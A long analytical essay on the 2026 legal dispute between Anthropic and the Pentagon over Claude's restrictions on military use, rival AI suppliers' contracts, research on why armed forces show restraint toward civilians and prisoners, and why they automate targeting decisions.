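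On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. It cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, and full-court rehearings are rare.

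The exclusion under the 2018 act stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes. In April the government appealed the preliminary order Lin had issued in March, and her final judgment may also face a long series of appeals.

### Reliability, control and the law

The two sides often argued past each other because they were disputing three things at once: whether Claude was reliable enough, whether a supplier may limit a lawful military use, and whether the law sets adequate limits. A person can consistently agree with Anthropic on one and with the Pentagon on another.

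Reliability is a matter for testing. Anthropic knew how Claude tended to fail, and the Pentagon knew the missions and could run its own trials. Amodei's judgement that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare was plausible at the start of 2026, given results like Drinkall's, but models improve quickly. A restriction that rests only on unreliability should end when a model passes an agreed test, but a flat prohibition includes no such test. The Pentagon could reply that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. That reply is good as long as the department follows the directive and keeps its testing rules, which it was under orders to revise in 2026.

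Whether a supplier should be able to limit lawful uses is a question about power, and it would remain even if Claude were perfect. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the department's side for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. If every supplier did so, one might forbid autonomous weapons, another strikes in cities, and a third any war it considered unjust. An elected government would then have to fight within terms that no voter had approved.

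Anthropic's best answer is that nobody has to sell a product for every purpose. The Pentagon knew the terms when it signed and could buy from competitors, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. This is convincing when the restrictions are few, public and settled before a war starts. It would be much less convincing if a supplier added a restriction during a war, after the armed force had come to depend on its model. It also supports only a right to end the business relationship, which both sides could have kept if the Pentagon had let the contract end without calling the company a security risk.

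An "any lawful use" standard protects people only as well as the law does. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not think it needed a warrant to use the data. The agency had approved searches of the American part of the data five times in two and a half years. Such searches were rare partly because analysts' time is scarce. A model that can connect location records, purchases and social media posts for millions of people removes that practical limit without any change in the law.

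Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. No US statute in force during the dispute banned them, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite. The department's own lawyers also make the first judgement of what is lawful, often in secret. If the law is too weak, Congress should change it, because Anthropic's contract could restrain only Anthropic's model. But that is no reason for a company to sell its model for the disputed use while Congress deliberates.

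### What other suppliers accepted

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published on 28 February allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's term would have forbidden this use even where the law and the directive allowed it.

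OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so a later, weaker version of Directive 3000.09 would not loosen the contract's limits. In early March, after criticism from the public and its own staff, the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. Amodei had called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the published clause on weapons does add little to existing policy.

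OpenAI's technical safeguards are more substantial. It agreed to supply the models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety filters, and to involve engineers with security clearances. This gives the company more practical control over how the Pentagon uses its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, a supplier that can update a live filter seems at least as able to "manipulate" a product as one that can only train the next version. The Pentagon treated the two companies differently because OpenAI accepted its clause.

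| Supplier | Lawful uses that the contract forbids | Technical control after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | None over a deployed model |
| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control | Runs its own filters in the cloud |
| Google, as reported | Apparently none that it can enforce | Must help adjust filters at the government's request |
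| xAI, as reported | None | Not public |

The entries for xAI and Google rest on press reports. Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. Such wording leaves the Pentagon to decide whether its own use meets that expectation. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for lawful operational use with a longer list of companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services.

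These deals weaken the claim that the Pentagon could not manage without Claude, and they support Hegseth's remark that other vendors would accept his terms. They also show that one supplier's refusal can achieve little by itself, because an armed force that wants an unrestricted model needs only one willing seller.

### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, turned the Pentagon's position into a wider policy. There is a strong case for its rule against vendors disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A crew that relies on a model to track incoming missiles should not lose it because the vendor's directors have changed their minds about the war, or because an intruder has used the vendor's access to shut it down.

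The rule would hardly have constrained Anthropic with Claude Gov, since the company could not disable a deployed model. It would constrain OpenAI more, because a filter that runs in the cloud can degrade a system at any time. It is less clear whether the rule also covers refusals. If a supplier delivers a model that declines to plan attacks on homes, and the Pentagon tests and accepts it, the supplier has not degraded it after acceptance. But if a later version declines more requests than the one it replaces, an official could reasonably call that degradation.

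A supplier that builds limits into an AI system before delivery should also describe them fully and let the armed force test them. That would address the Pentagon's most reasonable complaint, that it could not tell whether Claude would work when a crew needed it, but it would not satisfy a department that wants no limits set by suppliers.

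## Why operators choose restraint

An armed force can add its own limits to a munition or an AI model that the supplier sold without any, and it has selfish reasons to do so. Civilians whose relatives it kills may join the enemy, or stop telling soldiers where the enemy has buried bombs. Enemy soldiers who don't expect to survive surrender have less reason to stop fighting. An enemy government may mistreat prisoners in retaliation for the mistreatment of its own soldiers, and allies may close their bases to the force. Commanders may also refuse to use a weapon they can't predict or stop. Researchers have tested some of these effects much better than others.

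### How harm to civilians can help an enemy

Guerrillas live among civilians and depend on them for food, recruits and silence. An armed force can deter civilians from joining the guerrillas only if they are safer staying out of the war. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2016) therefore distinguishes selective violence, which targets individuals for what they are suspected of doing, from indiscriminate violence, which targets a whole group or place.

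Suppose soldiers kill 20% of a district's guerrillas in a year and 1% of everyone else. A farmer who stays out of the war reduces his risk of death by 19 percentage points. If artillery kills 10% of everyone instead, staying out does not make him safer. If the guerrillas have tunnels and lose only 6%, he is safer joining them.

By this definition, targeting software can be indiscriminate even when the bombs land where the crew aimed them. If a program selects men by age, neighbourhood and phone contacts, a man cannot get off its list by staying out of the war.

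Killing can also create enemies through revenge. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, told troops in his 2009 guidance that killing two insurgents out of ten might leave 20, because the dead men's relatives would want vengeance. He tightened the rules on air strikes near homes that year. According to Shaver and Shapiro (2017), US officials also justified the stricter rules on the grounds that civilian deaths could lose them the cooperation of local people.

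### Afghanistan and Iraq

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra and colleagues tested whether civilian casualties provoke revenge. They compared Afghan districts that had similar past trends in violence but differed in whether international forces had recently harmed civilians. A typical incident, with about two civilian casualties, led to six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. Casualties elsewhere in the country had no such effect, which suggests that people reacted more to what happened near them than to insurgent propaganda about distant air strikes.

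The same study found no comparable long-term reaction in Iraq, but Condra and Jacob Shapiro found a short-term one there in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012). Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. A reaction within days is more likely to come from residents withholding information than from new recruits, because residents can stop reporting bombs overnight, while bereaved relatives need time to find weapons and a unit to join.

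In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), Shaver and Shapiro used declassified data on tips to coalition forces in Iraq. They found that tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed them. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found that people in Afghanistan also gave the security forces intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians.

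These studies are good evidence that restraint can protect an armed force's own troops. They don't show how many later attacks to expect from a given number of civilian deaths, because the pattern differed between two wars involving many of the same armies.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher and colleagues studied data from the second half of 1969 on more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam. American officers regularly rated how much control the government or the Viet Cong insurgents had over each hamlet, and pilots' reports recorded where aircraft had attacked. The researchers counted a hamlet as bombed if aircraft attacked within two kilometres of its centre.

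Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of those near a September air attack were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51% of the others. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, 39% of the bombed ones had moved towards the government by December, compared with half of the unbombed ones.

A simple comparison like this can mislead, because aircraft mostly bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong. The researchers therefore matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. In the matched sample, bombing made a fully insurgent-controlled hamlet about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way.

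The study also used ratings of who controlled each hamlet in July and August to predict where bombs would fall in September, then related the predicted bombing to control in December. This method assumes that the earlier ratings add no information about December control once the September rating and the bombing are taken into account. That assumption is doubtful if the September ratings were inaccurate. One version of the calculation implies that bombing moved a hamlet by 9.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is impossible. The evidence that bombing helped the Viet Cong is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

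The economists Dell and Querubin made a cleaner comparison using the US military's hamlet scores. An algorithm combined officers' answers to many questions and rounded the result, and planners used the rounded scores to help direct air strikes. Two hamlets with almost the same underlying score could therefore fall into different categories and receive different amounts of bombing. Among such hamlets, bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

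The hamlet-scoring algorithm is the closest this research comes to modern targeting software. It only produced scores, and people still planned and flew the missions. But the villagers' reaction did not depend on whether a person or a formula had put their hamlet on the list.

### Shelling in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) reports the best-known contrary result, from a study of Russian artillery fire in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005. Much of the fire followed a doctrine of shelling at random times and places to make movement dangerous for insurgents. Lyall attributed most of the rest to drunken soldiers and accidents. The shelling was something like a natural experiment because it had little to do with a village's size, terrain or poverty.

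Lyall matched each of 159 artillery strikes on populated places with a similar village that the Russians had not shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after.

| | Average attacks before | Average attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 |

After allowing for the small drop in the matched villages, Lyall concluded that shelling reduced attacks by 24%. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents had not simply moved there. The shelling may have made it harder for the insurgents to move and get supplies. Lyall also suggests that residents may have blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop.

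The result seriously challenges the claim that killing civilians never works. Lyall estimates that the strikes prevented about 81 attacks, which would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. The strikes also killed at least 265 people, nearly four for each soldier or militiaman saved. A commander who gave those deaths no weight could order more shelling based on these figures.

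Lyall warned against using 90-day windows to draw conclusions about who wins a war. He also could not compare shelling with a campaign to win residents over, because Russia did not try one. A 2009 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency*, doubted that this kind of artillery fire is random. Matching reduces that problem, but Russian gunners may still have known something about the villages that Lyall didn't.

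Kocher and colleagues suggest two reasons why Chechnya might differ from Vietnam. Chechen fighters belonged to small village groups that neighbours could put pressure on, whereas the Viet Cong had a national hierarchy and outside support. The studies also measured different things. Attacks may be rare in a village because the insurgents have left, or because they control it so completely that they have nobody to attack.

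Zhukov (2023) offers another explanation, using data from Chechnya and other conflicts. Repression provokes more resistance up to a threshold, beyond which the state destroys the opposition faster than the opposition can recover. If that is right, an armed force that kills some civilians through carelessness may create enemies without crushing them. The finding gives a force that will not go past the threshold a strong reason for restraint, but it gives a ruthless force a reason for more violence.

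### Enemies who can surrender

A soldier who surrenders stops shooting and may tell interrogators where their comrades are. In *Why Do Soldiers Give Up on the Battlefield?* (2012), the political scientist Ryan Grauer argued that soldiers surrender when they think it gives them a better chance of staying alive, a judgement that depends partly on whether they expect humane treatment. He tested the theory on the First World War.

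Suppose a surrounded soldier thinks he has a 60% chance of surviving if he fights on until dark and a 90% chance if he surrenders. He has good reason to surrender. If he learns that the munitions overhead can't recognise a white cloth, he may put his chance of surviving surrender at 50%, and then he should keep fighting. Every extra hour he fights endangers the soldiers who sent the munitions.

By February 1942, about two million Soviet prisoners had died in German hands, many of them from hunger. That month Alfred Rosenberg, the Nazi minister for the occupied east, complained to the German high command that news of the prisoners' treatment had stiffened the Red Army's resistance and led to thousands of German deaths. Rosenberg was no humanitarian, so his complaint is stronger evidence that restraint can serve an army's own interests.

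Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, argue instead that soldiers fight only if they expect their comrades to fight too, so a mass surrender in one battle makes surrender more likely in the next. This theory gives less importance to the captor's behaviour, but the two explanations are compatible. If humane treatment persuades one unit to surrender, others may follow. A widely shared video of a drone killing men with their hands raised might prevent several such surrenders, although neither study tested this.

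People can surrender to a machine if someone is watching through it. In February 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at an American drone because they knew it was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had taken Russian prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Operators who use an autonomous munition with no link to its crew give up the advantage of taking prisoners this way, quite apart from any legal duty to accept surrender.

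### Prisoners and reciprocity

When two states fight, each usually holds prisoners from the other, so each can punish the other's abuses. The threat of retaliation can deter abuse, but retaliation can also spread it. In October 1942, Germany shackled more than a thousand Allied prisoners after finding British orders to tie captured Germans' hands, and Britain and Canada responded by shackling German prisoners.

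In *Order within Anarchy*, James Morrow found that the two sides in twentieth-century wars complied more with the laws of war, and matched each other's conduct more closely, when both had ratified the relevant treaty. According to The New Rambler's review of the book, *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow reasons that joint ratification leads each side to expect the other to comply as far as it can control its own troops. States that ratify the same treaties may already have been more inclined to show restraint, so ratification may not fully explain the difference.

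Morrow also found that compliance varies with how easily individual soldiers can break a rule. A government can decide centrally not to use poison gas, but it can't watch every soldier who takes a prisoner. Software could change this, because an armed force can program 10,000 munitions with the same rule against attacking someone who surrenders. If the rule works in all of them, the enemy has a clearer reason to reciprocate than if compliance depended on 10,000 frightened soldiers.

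The same uniformity makes mistakes more dangerous. An enemy will find it harder to blame a massacre on one soldier if identical munitions cause massacres in six places on one morning. Because the enemy can't read the code, it may mistake a faulty update for deliberate policy. An armed force that wants its restraint reciprocated therefore needs logs that could prove an accident, and a way to ground the whole fleet quickly.

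Reciprocity has failed in some of the largest wars. Geoffrey Wallace, a political scientist who studies prisoners of war, told Rutgers that long wars of attrition tempt states to abuse captives as a means of coercion or to exploit their labour. Captives' prospects are even worse when a state wants to conquer large areas, because captured soldiers might later resist its rule. An operator may have the most to gain from reciprocal treatment in the wars where the enemy is least likely to offer it.

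### Allies and bases

A force that fights far from home needs other governments' airfields, ports and airspace. In November 2011, US aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at border posts near Salala. Pakistan closed its land routes to NATO supplies for seven months and made the United States leave an air base. Leon Panetta, then the defence secretary, said using other routes cost about $100 million a month.

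People planned and carried out the attack at Salala, and the dead were soldiers. But an autonomous weapon that killed a host country's troops or villagers could do the same political damage, and the host might be less forgiving if it had never agreed to the weapon's presence. In June, the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published a letter asking whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory.

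This reason for restraint is weaker when an ally fears the common enemy more than accidents. It also gives an operator little incentive to protect civilians in places that no ally's public is watching.

### Predictable weapons and a mistaken order

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders must be able to foresee the effects of their weapons, so a simple system they understand may be preferable to a more advanced one they don't. A commander who can set a search area and call a munition back can use it near friendly troops. Without those limits, the commander might have to keep everyone kilometres away. Restraint makes the weapon more useful here, as the Patriot crews' experience in 2003 also suggests.

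Filler makes an argument about what commanders trust but gives no data. He also recognises the opposite danger, that an officer who rejects a more discriminating AI system because a slower human process feels safer may cause deaths the system would have avoided.

A Ranger officer's account shows how human judgement can fail even when everyone is trying to get it right. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost, eastern Afghanistan, in August 2009. Ramos's platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

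Ramos had the authority to refuse and the training to judge, but his information was misleading. The intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy. If the snipers and the machine-gunners were watching the same figures, their agreement was also much weaker confirmation than it seemed. A system that required a person to approve every shot would still have allowed this one.

Because a person had made the decision, someone could accept responsibility for it. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. He uses the incident to argue that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, where he thinks software can't judge intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open sea or sky. He also says AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions.

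His story supports that last point better than it supports his general conclusion, because one mistake by a skilled officer, recalled 17 years later, can't show that people judge better than machines. It is a good argument for software that compares a proposed target with the known positions of friendly troops and, when they overlap, blocks the shot or at least warns the officer. Even an operator with no interest in enemy civilians has reason to want that kind of restraint.

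### What carries over to machines and to wars between states

Nearly all the research on civilian harm concerns harm caused by human soldiers, pilots and gunners. Findings about how people respond to the harm itself should also apply to machines, because a family that loses a child to an autonomous drone has as much reason to stop helping the drone's owner as it would if a pilot had killed the child. Field studies have not yet settled whether people react more strongly to a killing by a machine or accept it more easily as an accident.

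These studies from Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam are much stronger evidence for protecting civilians than for requiring human approval of each strike. If a machine killed fewer bystanders than a human crew, the findings would be a reason to use the machine. The need to recognise surrender is a more direct reason for an operator to keep a person involved, at least until software can do it reliably.

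| Benefit to the operator | What the design needs | In a war between states |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks and recruits | Low civilian harm over the whole campaign, not only in each strike | Mostly relevant in occupied territory |
| More local intelligence | The same, and a way for residents to report errors | Mostly relevant in occupied territory |
| Enemy surrender | A sensor or a person who can recognise it in time to stop | Highly relevant on any front line |
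| Better treatment of prisoners | Uniform rules, logs and a way to ground the fleet | Relevant, but weaker in wars of attrition or conquest |
| Allied cooperation | Limits on area that a host government can check | Highly relevant if the operator needs foreign bases |
| Commanders' trust | Predictable behaviour and a working abort | Relevant, though jamming may block the abort |

Vietnam-era bombs could rarely hit a single house, but many modern munitions can. This accuracy lets an armed force be more selective if it also knows who is inside. But if it uses that accuracy to attack ten times as many doubtful targets, it could still kill as many civilians as before.

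In a war between two states, civilians behind the enemy's lines can't easily join an insurgency or phone in tips to the attacker. The case for sparing them then depends more on law, allies, reciprocity and the enemy's will to fight. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) found that bombing civilians rarely forced governments to concede. But Alexander Downes pointed out in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that states have sometimes attacked civilians and still won, though this doesn't prove that the attacks helped, since a stronger state may win anyway.

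### The civilian harm mitigation programme

The United States changed its assessment of these benefits twice in four years. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military first said it had successfully struck an Islamic State bomber. In January 2022, after newspaper investigations of this and many earlier strikes, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm and called the work a strategic as well as a moral imperative.

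The plan, which the Pentagon published that August, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put specialists in the commands that run operations. Some were to help commanders understand where civilians lived and what they depended on. Others were to look for confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits one's beliefs, which had contributed to the Kabul strike. The plan covered large wars against other states as well as counter-terrorism. Congress wrote the centre into law.

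Under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved in early 2025 to close the centre and later made the staff cuts that senior officers had advised against. In a speech to generals that September, Hegseth promised to drop "overbearing rules of engagement" in favour of "maximum lethality". His public case concerned fighting spirit and freedom of action, and did not rest on new evidence about how civilians, allies or enemy soldiers respond to harm. A separate, respectable argument for spending less on the programme is that much of the evidence for it came from wars against insurgents, while the Pentagon was preparing for a possible war with China, and that commanders would still have to obey the law without a special staff.

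The war with Iran was between states, but it still produced the kind of error that the plan was meant to prevent. The plan had created specialist posts for work such as checking whether a building was still in military use, though even a full staff might have failed to identify the school at Minab, given the pace of the first day's strikes.

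## Why operators reduce human judgement in battle

Armed forces that benefit from restraint also have practical reasons to take people out of decisions about using force. A ship under attack may have only seconds to fire, jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, and a military short of soldiers cannot give every drone its own crew. Some operators may also want machines because soldiers hesitate, refuse or can be blamed, but evidence for these motives is harder to find.

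### Speed

The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is close. A ship may not detect one until it is well inside the range of the ship's longer-range interceptors, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

Suppose a ship's radar stands 15 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres. The radar can first detect the missile about 25 kilometres away, according to the usual formula for the radar horizon, 4.12 × (√15 + √5). It then needs 10 seconds to confirm the track. The ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and its interceptor takes 10 seconds to launch and fly that far.

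| Event | Missile at 250 m/s | Missile at 750 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the horizon | 0 s | 0 s |
| Radar confirms the track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Last moment to order a launch | 70 s | 17 s |
| Missile is 5 km away | 80 s | 27 s |
| Impact if nobody fires | 100 s | 33 s |
| Time for a person to decide | 60 s | 7 s |

In a minute, a trained officer can check the track against known aircraft and ask a colleague. In seven seconds, the officer can press a button but has no time to check anything. If the ship also needs 15 seconds in reserve for a second shot, the officer still has 45 seconds for the slow missile. For the fast one, the order would have to come eight seconds before the radar had confirmed the track, which leaves no time for a human decision. Large attacks can also leave too little time, even when the missiles are slow. If each decision takes 10 seconds, one officer can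 deal with at most six slow missiles that arrive together.

US warships faced similar timelines when Yemen's Houthi forces attacked shipping in the Red Sea. Brad Cooper, who then led US naval forces in the region, told CBS that a ballistic missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as saying that this left a destroyer's captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of USS Carney had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to respond.

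Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that in January 2024 the automated Phalanx gun on another destroyer, USS Gravely, stopped a cruise missile about a mile from the ship. At 250 metres per second, the missile was about seven seconds from impact. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At the same speed, that distance gives a crew nearly a minute. Crews therefore had time for a human decision in most attacks, but almost none in this one. Attacks like this one are a good reason to have an automatic last line of defence, but not to automate every earlier shot.

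Automatic defences also make mistakes that a person might have caught. *The C-RAM in action* describes two cases. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a decoy cloud that the battleship Missouri had released, and four rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing its practice target.

The argument from speed is strongest when the target is an incoming munition, because nobody is aboard it and the gun crew may die if firing is delayed. Ukraine now has more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv, which fire clouds of shrapnel at jet-powered drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Even there, people have to decide in advance where the guns may point, because shrapnel fired over a suburb falls back to the ground.

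The argument from urgency is much weaker for planned strikes on buildings. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, point out that urgency did not rule out review in the targeting errors reported in Gaza and Iran. They are too confident that Claude identified the school in Minab, which the preliminary US findings did not establish. But their point about time doesn't depend on that, because a building that has stood in the same place for years does not require a decision in seconds, as a mobile launcher about to fire might.

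### Jamming

Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, who steers by watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer beside the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is 10,000 times stronger. Hills may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds of the attack, when steering matters most.

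Engineers have several answers to this problem, and only one of them lets the drone choose its own target.

| Answer to jamming | What a person still decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Everything up to impact | The cable limits the drone's range and can snag |
| Navigation by stored images | The location to attack, before launch | Nobody can see who is there when the drone arrives |
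| Lock-on | The individual target | Nobody can call off the attack after the link fails |
| Onboard target selection | The area and type of target | Software picks the individual vehicle or person |

*Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has fitted some of its long-range Geran drones with stored map images. The drones find their way by comparing these images with the ground below, instead of using satellite navigation, which Ukraine can jam. This does not make them choose a target. With lock-on, the pilot marks a truck on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it. A person has selected the target, but if the link fails and the driver then gets out with raised hands, nobody can stop the drone.

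*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS in March 2025, gives the best-known figures on what such software achieves. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These findings are consistent, since a crew needs five to ten drones per hit on average at a 10–20% success rate, and fewer than one and a half at 70–80%.

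CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in high hit rates. The comparison was not a controlled trial, and Ukrainian forces accepted hits within a "reasonable radius" instead of at a precise point. Even if the true improvement were half as large, few commanders would give it up. But the improvement came from lock-on software, which guides a drone to its target, and people still decided what to attack. The hit rates are therefore good evidence for lock-on but little evidence for letting drones select targets.

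Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million that it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). One operator told Euromaidan Press that early AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets by themselves.

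The technology improved quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for winged drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. Most of this guidance still covers only the end of the flight, which *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych) describes as the final several hundred metres. In June 2026, pilots still flew the drones by hand up to that point, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), which adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. In September, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (UNN, 2026) reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator.

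The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses more than 100 kilometres behind Russian lines, may go further. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the drone can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select it without a connection to the pilot. He adds that the exact role of the AI is unclear. The manufacturer would not comment, and the Ukrainian army did not reply. A Russian Telegram channel credits the Hornet with a success rate above 80%. The figure comes without a definition of success or a count of attacks, though Russians have little reason to overstate it.

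Fibre-optic cables let pilots keep control of their drones despite jamming, because a drone that trails a cable has no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired a Ukrainian committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. Fibre-guided drones cannot replace the Hornet, though, because no drone of that size can carry enough cable to reach Mariupol. Jamming makes onboard target selection attractive mainly at long range, against targets whose exact position the crew does not know before launch.

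### Mass

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them each month. Each strike typically takes three to six people, so 300 simultaneous attacks would need 900 to 1,800. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its armed forces want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat. This has moral as well as military value, because a crew that can stay away from the front is less likely to die there.

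Soldiers can still exercise judgement when they are away from the front. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people still operated the machines remotely. The attack protected soldiers but did little to solve the shortage of operators.

In the 2004 paper *Fan-out*, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood gave a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can run. They divided the time a robot stays usefully active after receiving attention by the time that attention takes. If a drone needs 30 seconds of an operator's time every five minutes, one operator can handle ten. Better autopilots can greatly raise that number by reducing how often each drone needs help with flying.

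Deciding whether to attack takes a person just as long when an autopilot flies the drone. Suppose 300 drones each find one possible target an hour, and a proper decision takes two minutes. The decisions take 600 minutes of work an hour, so ten people would have to work without breaks. Delays grow when many targets appear at once. If 20 drones find a convoy in the same minute and one officer handles them all, the last drone waits 40 minutes for an answer, and by then the convoy has gone. An operator can add reviewers, let targets escape, or approve targets in groups.

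Approving targets as a group can still involve real judgement. An officer who has seen a column of tanks can approve an attack on the whole column and leave software to assign a drone to each tank. But an order to attack every vehicle in a district until dawn leaves the important choices to the software. The use of large numbers of drones is therefore a strong reason to automate flying, collision avoidance and the division of work among drones, but a weaker reason to automate the choice of target.

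The United States is preparing to fight on this scale. The Pentagon gave its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $225 million when the group started in late 2025, then asked Congress for roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget. In March, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard that US forces had just used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, in Iran.

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer that would link the buying of drones with their use in operations. He said Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and the Pentagon wants it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. An internal memo of 30 November set a 7 January deadline for nominating its commander and described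 its mission as providing "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

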